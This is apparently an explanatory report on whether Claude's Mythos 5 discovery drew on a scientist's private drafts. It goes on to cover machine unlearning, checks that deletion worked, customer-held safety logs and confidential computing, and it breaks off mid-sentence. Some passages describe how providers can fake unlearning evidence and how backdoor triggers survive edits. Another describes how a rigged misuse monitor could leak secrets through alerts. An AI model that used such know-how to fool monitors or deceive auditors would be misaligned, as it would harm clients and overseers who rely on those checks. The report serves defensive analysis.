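Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing its findings. The team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN that drafts of his dissertation were on a private Claude account, and that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) carried an Anadolu news agency interview in which he said that extensions also let Claude reach his team's Google Drive and Slack messages.

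Mestre worried that training might have used what his team shared, but he said he could not show that Anthropic had used his work, and he did not allege that it had taken the work deliberately. His main objection was to the phrase "autonomous discovery". He thought the search had probably relied more on human guidance and existing knowledge than the phrase implied.

Anthropic told The New York Times that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Anthropic also said it knew of no published work that described the system. It did not answer CNN's request for comment.

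The denial goes further than Anthropic's general policy, which allows training on chats from individual accounts whose owners have turned on the training setting. The two are compatible because a company doesn't have to use all the data its policy allows. But the policy is not evidence for the denial, and outsiders have no manifest or data commitment to check the denial against.

There is some evidence that Claude found the pattern independently. In their technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats while it read raw DNA, and that they traced this to signals inside the Mythos 5 model that respond to repeated DNA. Neither finding rules out an influence from training, which could have made the model more inclined to look at these viruses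 or to rate the pattern as interesting.

The match is more suspicious if a model that had never trained on the drafts would be unlikely to find the same thing. Suppose an observer initially sees a 5 percent chance that the drafts were in the training data, and a model trained on them would find the pattern 80 percent of the time. If a model not trained on them would find it half the time, the match raises the observer's estimate only to about 8 percent. If that model would find it 1 percent of the time, the estimate rises to about 81 percent.

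Each side's account weakens part of its own case. The more remarkable Anthropic's discovery was, the harder it is to explain a match with private drafts as coincidence. Mestre argues that the agents received a narrow question about one family of enzymes and worked on data that experts had already prepared. If he is right, the discovery was less autonomous, but an innocent match was also more likely. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers know about these systems, which also suggests coincidence.

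Several kinds of evidence could have narrowed the question:

- The account's records would show whether it was on a commercial plan or an individual one, and whether the training setting was on when Mestre's team uploaded its drafts.
- The date on which Anthropic fixed the training data for Mythos 5 would rule out anything the team shared later. Mestre told The New York Times that his team knew of the repeats more than a year earlier, so the date alone might not clear the company.
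- A commitment to the training data, made before the announcement, would let an independent examiner search for passages from the drafts. The examiner would need to search for short runs of text, because a draft pasted into a chat would never match a whole document.
- The complete prompts and transcripts of the search would show how much direction people gave, and whether any of the team's files entered the context.

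The nickname "jumbotron" is an accidental canary. An examiner could ask Mythos 5, without tools or memory, to complete sentences about these enzymes and measure the probability it gives to that word. A high probability would be weaker evidence than it would be for a planted random number, because the team did not choose the word at random and a model might arrive at the pun from "jumbo" by itself. The examiner would also have to check that nobody on the team had used the word in public.

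To address the central uncertainty, someone could rerun the search with the same prompt and data but a model from a company to which Mestre's team had never sent its work. Bot Mutiny reports that the original search used 215.6 million tokens, so a rerun would cost about 2,200 dollars at ten dollars per million. If several runs found the repeats, the match would look unremarkable, but if none did, the result would be ambiguous, because the other model might be worse at biology.

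Anthropic could still provide most of this, but a data commitment is useful only if it predates the dispute. An examiner who received a list of training data in October would have to trust that it was the list from before September. Mestre has asked for more basic protections. These would require AI companies to clearly separate the data that models process for users from training data, and would let users check which connected services an agent can reach.

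## If the code was used in training, can it be removed?

A provider that finds a client's code in its training data can remove it from a model in two ways. It can retrain the model without the code, or it can use machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the code. Retraining is more reliable because the new weights are computed without the code, but it can be very expensive.

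Training a trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, at an estimated six operations per weight per token. On 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, that takes 69 days and, at two dollars per chip-hour, costs about 33 million dollars. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy methods for AI, also says that training a large language model may take months. A provider is unlikely to retrain a model because one client asks.

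Removing the code costs much less if it entered during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. If the provider fine-tuned the same model for security work on 5 billion tokens of past audits, it could go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning, drop the payments company's files and repeat the fine-tuning for about 17,000 dollars. Audit transcripts seem more likely to be used in fine-tuning than in initial training because they show an agent at work. A client whose code went into fine-tuning should therefore first ask the provider to repeat the fine-tuning without it.

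### Retraining only part of a model

A provider can make later deletions cheaper by planning for them. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, describe the best-known design, SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The provider divides the training data into separate shards, say 20.
2. It trains one model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a checkpoint after each slice.
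3. It combines the 20 models to answer each query.
4. When a client asks for deletion, the provider finds the shard with the client's data, returns to the last checkpoint before the affected slice and trains onward without that data.

If each model passes once through ten equal slices of its shard, deleting data from a random slice means repeating 55 percent of that shard's training on average, or about 3 percent of the whole. This reduction in retraining is only possible if the provider keeps each client's data together. If the provider scattered the payments company's 1,000 training records at random, each shard would hold about 50, and the provider would have to retrain all 20 models.

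SISA guarantees that the affected data is gone, but it weakens the product because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The provider also has to run 20 models to answer one question. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes SISA as giving up quality for deletion that takes little compute. Some variants freeze one large model and retrain only small add-on modules, called adapters. That could suit a provider that fine-tunes on client data, as long as the frozen model never trained on that data.

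Exact deletion is almost free for some simple models, because the data enter them only through sums. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, use a fixed procedure to turn each image into a list of numbers φ, and then calculate the weights W directly:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G = Σ φφᵀ and B = Σ φyᵀ

Here y is the image's label and λ is a setting that keeps the weights small. Deleting an image means subtracting its terms from G and B and solving again. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error. But with hand-designed features, the model classified only 49 percent of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With features from a large frozen model it reached 98 percent, but the guarantee did not cover the data used to train the frozen model. A language model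 learns its features from its training data, so it has no equivalent sums from which to subtract one client's code.

### Changing the finished weights

Unlearning starts with a list of the records to remove, called the forget set, which can be hard to compile. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a request may not correspond to any known training records, because a fact can come from sources nobody has identified. A provider could quickly find exact copies of the payments company's files but might miss a summary of the company's refund rules in a different dataset.

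Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training moves the weights to make a text more probable, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way. The provider usually combines it with ordinary training on retained data, so that the model keeps its other abilities:

θ_new = θ + η ∇L(θ, forget set) − η ∇L(θ, retained data)

The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the first term can keep raising it until the model is ruined. Gradient ascent also doesn't reverse the original training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that ascent takes the model along a new path, and that the same weights encode both the unwanted text and unrelated abilities.

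The finished model may not contain enough information to determine what retraining without the client's code would produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) gives the example of a classifier whose boundary between two categories depends only on the few training examples nearest to it. Two different datasets can produce the same classifier, but deleting the same examples from both and retraining can produce two very different classifiers, because examples that made no difference before now set the boundary. A method that uses only the original model and the deleted examples can't determine which one to aim for.

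Negative preference optimisation (NPO) stops gradient ascent from running away. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent update by

2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

where β is a setting the developer chooses. With β = 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as likely as before. The pushing nearly stops by then, and the provider can add training on retained data here too.

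Teacher-student scrubbing, or SCRUB, trains a copy of the model, the student, to match the probabilities of a fixed copy, the teacher, on retained data and to differ from them on the forget set. This target doesn't specify how much the probabilities should differ. A student that assigns the code extremely low probability has gone too far, because a model retrained without the code would still predict much of it.

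Researchers have studied unlearning less for source code than for prose. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) described the subject as largely unexplored. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) presents CodeEraser, which applies gradient ascent to sensitive passages and ordinary training to the code around them. It suits a repository in which a few hundred lines are secret and the rest is boilerplate, but someone has to mark the secret lines.

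All these methods cause some damage. *OriginBlame* (2026) compared forget sets that a tracking tool had picked line by line, forget sets made of whole pages, and forget sets picked at random. In all 18 unlearning runs, the model became worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep.

### Why the certified methods stay small

Unlike gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, certified methods come with a proof that the new model is statistically close to a retrained one, within the limit ε. Most of these proofs require a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. This makes it possible to calculate how far that point moves when a record is removed, then add enough noise to hide any remaining error. A language model's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the order of the data and on chance, so these proofs don't apply to it.

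Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with proofs for non-convex losses. One of them, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier training checkpoint and continues training on only the retained data. Its proof covers only training that uses the entire dataset in every step, whereas developers of language models use a small batch at a time. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) leaves open whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the record being removed. It reaches a full certificate for noisy training only in ridge regression, the simple kind of model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve with sums.

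The proofs do seem to make a practical difference. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that adds a random half of the candidate batches to the training data, trains a model and then unlearns them. The auditor uses the resulting model to guess which batches were included. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could only guess at random, and any better score gives a minimum value for ε. In tests on small images and on Shakespeare's text, this minimum was very small for the certified methods. For methods without a proof, including gradient ascent, it often exceeded 50 or 60, which is far too high for the guarantee to rule anything out.

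The audit can show that a claimed guarantee is false, but a small minimum value doesn't prove it true. The auditor also has to train and unlearn many times, so the results describe the algorithm rather than a provider's single run for a client.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

The two standard benchmarks for removing training data from language models date from 2024. TOFU fine-tunes a model on questions and answers about invented authors, so the fine-tuning data is the model's only source of information about them. The developer then has to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. TOFU mainly tests whether the model has lost the information about those authors and kept the rest.

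MUSE tests removal on news articles and books. It checks whether the model can still recite the removed text, whether it still knows the contents, and whether membership inference reveals that the text was in the training data. It also measures how well the model keeps its other abilities and how larger or repeated removal requests affect the results. TOFU and MUSE gave researchers shared tests, but both are easier than the payments company's case because the evaluator knows exactly which texts to remove.

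Newer comparisons show that results depend heavily on how much a model has to forget. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on models with up to 8 billion weights and scored them from 0 to 1. On the largest model, gradient ascent with retained-data training scored 0.879 for keeping other knowledge when it removed 1 percent of TOFU's authors. When it removed 10 percent, it scored 0.968 for forgetting but only 0.016 for keeping other knowledge. On the same 10 percent task, NPO scored 0.872 for forgetting and 0.604 for keeping other knowledge.

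Some recent methods score much higher. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.970 for removing 1 percent of the authors from a model with 3 billion weights, compared with 0.828 for the best of seven older methods. These scores are for the model immediately after unlearning, but a provider may later train it further or compress it.

### How removed content comes back

Light further training can undo much of the forgetting. A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on the forget set and measures how quickly it recovers the text. Even a model that had never trained on the text would learn something, so the fair comparison is with a model retrained without it. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the removed answers. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining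 did. A single pass over the forget set also undid some of the forgetting achieved by BLADE and its closest rival.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained image classifiers on poisoned images so that a small visual trigger would make them give a wrong answer. With only 10 percent of the poisoned images identified, an edit to the final layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent. The trigger worked again after one to ten further training steps on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images. A clean model barely changed after a step on the same images. The earlier layers of the edited model still encoded the trigger, and the edit had only stopped it from affecting the output.

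In the same experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained on everything except the 10 percent of the poisoned images they had identified. The trigger still worked 76 to 100 percent of the time, because the other 90 percent of the poisoned images were still in the data. Likewise, if a provider finds one copy of the payments company's code and misses nine, even exact retraining without that copy will do little to remove the code.

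*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this weakness to existing methods mostly altering the strongest directions in the model's internal representations, where further training easily reverses the changes. Changes to weaker directions last longer. Outsiders usually can't retrain a frontier model, so the main risk to a client is the provider's own training. The next release may start from the unlearned weights, and ordinary training could bring back part of what the provider removed.

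Removed content can also come back when a provider quantizes the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to make it smaller and cheaper to run. A four-bit number can take only 16 values. If these are 0.01 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0318, both versions round to 0.03 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9 percent of weights rounded to the same value before and after standard unlearning, and that over 80 percent of the removed knowledge came back in some settings. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54 percent at four bits.

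The effect varies. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found it in every gradient-based method it tested, but the gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes a method that is less affected. Four-bit storage raised its score for reciting the removed news articles from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and its score for knowing their contents from 19 to 29. A provider can easily check for this failure by testing the compressed version it runs instead of the full-precision one.

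*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more thorough remedy, in which the developer unlearns the data and then trains a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the result. The new model relearns the data much more slowly because it copied the old model's behaviour and not its weights. But training another model removes much of the saving that made unlearning attractive.

### Testing the test

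A client told that its code is gone will want evidence. The provider would usually run a membership test on the removed records and some unseen ones, and count an AUC near 0.5 as success. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) first asked whether that test works on a model whose fine-tuning never included the records.

Researchers fine-tuned two models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records and then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The base models had probably trained on those 200 records already, so the repeat removed only the effect of fine-tuning. The test was meant to detect only that effect, so the AUC should have been close to 0.5. It was 0.474 and 0.473 on a benchmark of scientific abstracts, but 0.122 and 0.257 on a benchmark of books. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the test separates the groups well but with its verdicts reversed. An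 auditor relying on it would have wrongly accused a provider that had done everything right.

The likely cause was the comparison group. The comparison books came from a different population than the removed books, and the base models had probably not trained on them, so the test was partly detecting the kind of book. When Gulati and Wunder compared the removed books with others from the same pool that they had also left out of the fine-tuning, the larger model's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this comparison after seeing the first result, and on only one of the two models, but the result fits the problem with control texts that affects membership inference in general.

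They then judged gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, all with training on retained data. The verdict comes from the smaller model on the abstracts, one of the two settings where the test had proved valid. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions at once:

- The AUC had to fall between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the removed records had to rise by at least half as much as under retraining, with little change on the retained records.
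- The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could rise by at most 10 percent on retained and unseen data.

The retrained models passed in all three repetitions, while no tested configuration of the three methods passed. An acceptable AUC isn't enough on its own. Four of the seven gradient ascent settings had average AUCs in the acceptable range, but these models' perplexity on retained data was between 13 and 49 million times its earlier value. The test couldn't detect the removed records because the models no longer predicted anything properly.

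This is strong evidence against accepting an AUC on its own, but weaker evidence about the methods, because Gulati and Wunder used small models, one type of fine-tuning and three repetitions. They also don't claim that the method families fail in general.

### What a dishonest provider can fake

No test of a model's outputs can prove that the code is gone from its weights. To prove this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues start with any model that gives the right answers, add the original model's internal features to one of its hidden layers, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The added features don't change any answer, but the model now contains everything the original stored. This might not matter to a client that only sends queries, but a few training steps could reconnect the features.

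A provider can also fake the outputs without changing most of the model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* demonstrates two ways to do this for image classifiers. The first changes only the final layer. The second recognises the exact images on the deletion list and returns answers borrowed from images the model never trained on. They passed three output-based tests in 97.0 and 97.7 percent of attempts respectively. A language-model provider could try the second method with a filter that detects the payments company's files and substitutes ordinary-looking probabilities.

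The paper's proposed check runs the original and the unlearned model on the removed data and on similar retained data, then tests whether the internal representations (the numbers inside the network) changed specifically for the removed data. It gave the right result for 98.9 percent of requests to remove a whole category and 94.9 percent of requests to remove individual images. It rejected more than 99 percent of the fakes.

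However, the verifier has to trust that the software running the models reports their internal numbers accurately, and that the submitted model is the one customers use. The check can also pass incomplete removals, which a client with a few hundred secret lines of code would find hard to accept. When the provider had removed only three-quarters of the requested data, the check still passed 84 percent of the category requests and 65 percent of the image requests.

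Tiwary and colleagues deal with a different problem, which is that a provider may have forgotten the data but have nothing to show for it. Their evidence is a gap, calculated by the provider:

gap = average over tokens of [log p(token | original model) − log p(token | unlearned model)]

A large gap on the client's text and a small one on everything else suggest deletion. If a method leaves no clear gap, a further round of training creates one. The target is a gap of 6, which makes each token of the client's text about 400 times less likely on average.

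Outsiders could also see a gap that large, so Tiwary and colleagues hide it. The original model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts that show a large gap and tries again. This improves most of the scores, but the original model stays in service with the client's data still in its weights, and the unlearned model works only as a detector. The provider has therefore removed nothing under the definition based on exact retraining, even though its evidence looks nearly perfect. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that someone who obtained the weights could use the artificial gap to extract the data the client wanted removed.

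In *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026), the provider prepares for deletion during training by adding a small secret matrix, or passport, for each deletion that a client might request. The active passport determines what the model appears to know, so changing it takes effect at once and needs no data. An authority that holds the secret training matrices can reconstruct the passport from the released weights and check that it is the right one. But the base weights don't change, and a provider that kept the other passports could switch back. Hendrix and colleagues tested the method on small image datasets.

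| Check | Whom the client must trust | What a dishonest provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Wunder: comparison with exact retraining | Whoever retrains and chooses the comparison records | Have one model tested and run another |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues: guessing across many runs | The auditor who runs the algorithm | Use a different algorithm on the client's data |
| Tiwary and colleagues: gap between two models | The provider, which calculates the gap | Keep using the original model, as the design intends |
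| *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*: internal representations | The software that runs the models, and whoever supplies them | Submit a different model, or remove only part of the data |
| Hendrix and colleagues: reconstructed passport | The authority with the secret matrices | Switch back to an old passport after the check |

Xue and colleagues add that a model can pass one kind of test and fail another, so a provider could publish only the favorable results. The client and provider should agree on the tests, comparison data and pass marks before the provider starts unlearning.

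### What carries over to a frontier model

The proof about outputs also applies to frontier models, because it doesn't depend on a model's size. The practice of trying a test on a retrained model first carries over too. The scores are much less useful, because the language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights and the checks of internal representations used image classifiers. Most experiments also removed data from fine-tuning, where each record has a fairly strong effect.

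A client's code would be a very small part of a frontier model's initial training data, so a provider could easily claim to have removed it, and the claim would be hard to confirm. If the code's trace is too faint for a membership test to detect before unlearning, the test will also detect nothing afterward, whether or not the provider did anything.

Unlearning is far cheaper than retraining, which gives the provider a reason to prefer it. Ten passes over the payments company's 5 million tokens and ten over an equal amount of retained data would take about 170 chip-hours, or 330 dollars, a hundred-thousandth of the cost of the full training run. But using three retrained models to test whether the unlearning worked, as in Gulati and Wunder's experiment, would cost about 100 million dollars if the code had entered in the initial training, and about 50,000 dollars if it had entered in fine-tuning.

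In the fine-tuning case, the provider could simply deploy a retrained model. Gulati and Wunder make the same point, and see retraining as a way to calibrate a test that the provider can use for many later requests. That is reasonable for a company that fine-tunes often, but a client would have to accept that a result from earlier requests applies to its own.

### The copies that unlearning misses

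Unlearning changes only one set of weights, but a provider has many. It saves checkpoints throughout training, keeps old releases for comparison and may have copies running at resellers. Every checkpoint saved after the code entered training still holds a trace of it. The provider also has a reason to keep such a copy, because two of the verification methods, Tiwary and colleagues' gap and the check of internal representations, need the original model.

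An old checkpoint also makes it easier to learn what was deleted from the new one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an attacker who compared models from before and after a single exact deletion could identify the deleted record with an AUC of 0.9998. With the new model alone, the attacker did no better than chance. Identifying deleted records is harder when they are rare. Gulati and Wunder estimate that if one record in a hundred had been deleted, only 37 to 79 percent of the records flagged by their two best detectors would be deleted ones. Tiwary and colleagues cite work that reconstructs deleted text by comparing the models from before and after deletion. A client should therefore ask the provider to destroy the old weights once any check is complete.

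Later models can inherit traces of the code. If a provider builds its June model from the weights of its March model, unlearning the code from the March model in July won't change the June model. Distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, passes information on less directly. *Leaky Students* (2026) cites findings that distillation can reveal which texts were in the teacher's training data as well as the student's. A student distilled before the teacher's unlearning may keep what the teacher has since lost, but distilling a student afterward is one of the better ways to make forgetting last.

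Traces of the code are hardest to identify in data that the model generated. Providers use models to write practice problems, grade answers and produce examples for the next model. If the model wrote a million programming exercises, a few might include the payments company's 7,350-dollar refund limit, and many more might reflect the way its code is organised without repeating a line of it. A search for the company's text would find the exercises that include the limit but miss those that only reflect the code's organisation. The provider could discard everything the model generated after training on the code, if it recorded which model produced each file. Deleting only the model, as regulators have sometimes ordered, would leave those files and every model trained on them in place.

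## Can an audit be run so that the company keeps nothing?

Deletion and unlearning both start after the provider has the client's code. A client can avoid some of that exposure by keeping the audit's records in its own storage, having the provider process the code in hardware that the provider's staff cannot see into, or running a model on its own machines.

### Keeping the records in the client's cloud

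Anthropic's 30-day rule exists because its safety monitoring compares requests over time, so someone has to store them. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the client can store them. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after more than 100 companies, including large US banks, had helped design it. Kovacs (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it had entered public beta.

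With all its options switched on, an audit under EFS would go roughly like this:

1. The payments company's software sends a request that contains code. The provider's servers run the model on the readable text and return the answer.
2. The provider writes the prompt and the answer to the payments company's own cloud storage, encrypted with a key that the company controls.
3. Automated software reads a rolling window of these records and looks for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as signs of stolen credentials or of an attempt to build a cyberattack.
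4. If the software finds such a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which the company's security team picks up from its storage or through an API.

According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the records once they reach the customer's storage. Staff at these companies can't read the conversations, and the companies don't train models or classifiers on them. If the client uses Amazon Bedrock or the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring.

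Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A client that "has EFS" may have switched on only one of them, so a payments company whose auditor mentions EFS should ask which are on.

Storage costs almost nothing. At four bytes a token, the payments audit's 400 million tokens of requests take up 1.6 gigabytes. If the monitor reread all of it every day for a month, the transfer would cost about four dollars at nine cents a gigabyte. The larger cost is staff time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts, and a security audit could produce many false ones.

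EFS also doesn't fully cover several features that an auditor might use. Anthropic's hosted agents don't run under it. The code-execution tool does, but EFS doesn't cover the data the tool handles. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. Recent versions of its web search tool use code execution by default, so an agent that looks up a known vulnerability could send data outside EFS's coverage without anyone noticing. Anthropic did not name Claude Security among the products EFS would support. The payments company would do better to run the agent's tools and store its notes on its own machines, and send only the model requests to Anthropic.

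Anthropic's retention terms let it keep flagged content for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer has. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no copies remain after the transfer. Whether the clause applies to EFS needs a written answer before the audit. If it does, the sessions most likely to stay on Anthropic's servers are the ones in which the agent worked out how to attack the client.

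### What an alert can give away

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing follows a similar plan, but OpenAI also receives each alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share more information in an appeal.

If such a narrow signal has 20 categories and four levels of severity, each alert has 80 possible values, or about 6.3 bits of information. At that rate, 150 alerts would carry less than 120 bytes, far too little for a copy of the client's code. But a random password of 16 letters and digits has about 95 bits, so a monitor that someone had rigged to leak it could do so in 16 alerts. The payments company would at least see 16 baseless alerts in its own queue.

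A Safety Case could reveal more because it describes what happened. Even a case that quotes no prompt could report that an agent exploited an unchecked field in the refund service, which is derived data. Teams can also fetch cases through an API, so the provider's servers probably hold them or can rebuild them. The client should ask to see a sample case.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public and that OpenAI planned to publish a white paper in September. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI company ask where the company stores it, how long it keeps it, and what it does with it. Customer-held storage gives a client much better answers to the first two questions, but for the third the client still depends on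 software that the provider wrote and runs.

### What a key held by the client adds

A client can control the key to its records even if they stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes how Anthropic encrypts messages with data keys, then encrypts ("wraps") the data keys with a master key that the client keeps at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To read a stored message, Anthropic's software must send that cloud service a request to unwrap the data key, and the service logs the request.

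This log is better evidence than Anthropic's own access log because another company writes it. If the payments company finished its audit in March and sees in the log that somebody used the key in May, it has good reason to ask why. But an entry shows only that Anthropic's software used the key, not which employee or program requested the text.

The client can also revoke the key, which makes all the stored data unreadable without asking Anthropic to delete anything. This includes backups, because they use the same key. Revocation takes up to an hour, and nobody can undo it. Since Anthropic permanently attaches a key to a whole workspace, the payments company should create a new workspace for each audit, so that it can destroy one audit's records without losing the others.

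The key doesn't protect data in caches, most data that Anthropic keeps for less than 24 hours, or anything written before the client switched the key on. More importantly, it doesn't protect text after decryption. The model and the monitor both have to read the code, and a program that reads a file once can copy it. One of the banks that helped design EFS said in a comment that Anthropic published, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," but the client can check only the custody.

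Customer-held storage does help against outsiders. An intruder who broke into the provider's log database would not get the client's records, and neither would a court that ordered the provider to hand over its logs. Until the payments company deletes the copy in its own cloud, a lawsuit against the company could still reach it, including the complete list of the company's security flaws.

### How confidential computing works

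凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, described privacy at both companies as moving from a promise not to look at the data to an architecture in which the company cannot see it. That overstates the protection of customer-held storage, where the provider's servers still handle readable text. It better describes confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-isolated environment designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it.

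Here is how the payments company could send a file to such an environment:

1. **Measured start-up.** As the server starts, each component hashes the next one before running it: firmware, operating system, then the program that serves the model. The chip combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
2. **Signed attestation.** The environment creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside. The chip then signs a statement that contains the measurement, the public key and a random number that the client has just sent.
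3. **The client's check.** The client's software confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, using certificates from the chip's maker. It also checks that its own random number is there, so that nobody can replay an old statement, and that the measurement matches a build the client has approved.
4. **Encryption.** The client encrypts the file so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The provider's network and the server's ordinary operating system see only scrambled data.
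5. **Processing.** The environment decrypts the file and runs the model. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to its memory chips. The graphics chips that do most of the work need their own protection and their own attestation.
6. **Erasure.** The program clears its memory and discards the session's keys.

The measurement is a chain of hashes. If H is the hash function, cᵢ is the i-th component and ‖ means joining two values together, each step computes

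mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Changing one byte of any component changes every later value, so if a provider added a line of logging code to its server program, the final measurement would be different and the client's software would not send the file.

The client infers the erasure in step 6 from the program's code, since no signature confirms it. Ordinarily, a provider can't prove that data is gone, because it could have copied the file first. Confidential computing gets around this by letting the client know in advance which program will see the file. If that program never writes prompts to storage and the hardware keeps everything else out, the provider has no chance to copy the file.

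The same reasoning covers the weights, because a program that only runs inference cannot train on the code. If the start-up process also hashes the weights, a client who only uses an API can check from the attestation which model answered, which a published weight hash alone doesn't allow.

The client has to repeat the check for every server. The payments audit has 200 sessions, so if each stays on one server, the client's software needs up to 200 attestations. Phala sells confidential computing, but an intruder took over one of its servers while it was running without its full protections. A client that trusted the brand would have noticed nothing, while one that demanded an attestation should have seen it fail.

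### Who inspects the software?

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. A server whose program copied every prompt to a hidden disk would still produce a valid signature for that program's measurement. Someone has to read the program to work out what it does.

Apple made this possible on a large scale with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the measurement of each production build in a public log that it can add to but not edit, and a phone sends requests only to servers whose measurement is in that log. Apple also publishes the software within 90 days of listing it and pays researchers who find serious flaws. For up to three months, people may be using a build that no outsider has examined. But Apple could not quietly remove a malicious build from the log, so releasing one would carry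 a high risk of exposure.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Google and Meta as running systems of this kind too, but outsiders can't examine them all equally well. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open system for serving language models on off-the-shelf confidential hardware, says Google's assurances are difficult to verify because Google has released neither the source code of its version nor a compiled copy. It also describes Anthropic's published work as a high-level overview with nothing that others could deploy. That work, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, covers hiding the customer's data from the provider and hiding the model from everyone else.

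A frontier provider might not copy Apple, partly to protect secrets about its model, since its serving software may contain engineering tricks worth a lot of money to competitors. As a compromise, an independent laboratory could read that software in confidence and publish the measurements it has approved. The payments company would then have to trust the laboratory's skill and independence instead of the provider's word.

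Updates would complicate this. If the provider changed its software weekly, the laboratory would have to inspect 52 builds a year, and an urgent security fix might have to wait for approval. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists software updates among the open problems, along with incidents, appeals and where to draw the boundary of trust. Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. If the misuse monitor also ran inside the isolated environment, an inspector could confirm that only alerts leave it.

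The inspector should also check everything that leaves the environment besides the model's answers. A server has to send out token counts for billing and probably some error reports. If a crash report includes the text that caused the crash, part of the client's code ends up in an ordinary log, even though the program stores no prompts. The size and timing of encrypted messages can also reveal a little about their contents.

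### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI began testing this approach with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders can verify the hardware's security. The product is in alpha and available as an API preview. OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has given no date, and it hadn't published prices when the test began.

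For the payments company, the value of Private Inference depends on details that an announcement can't settle:

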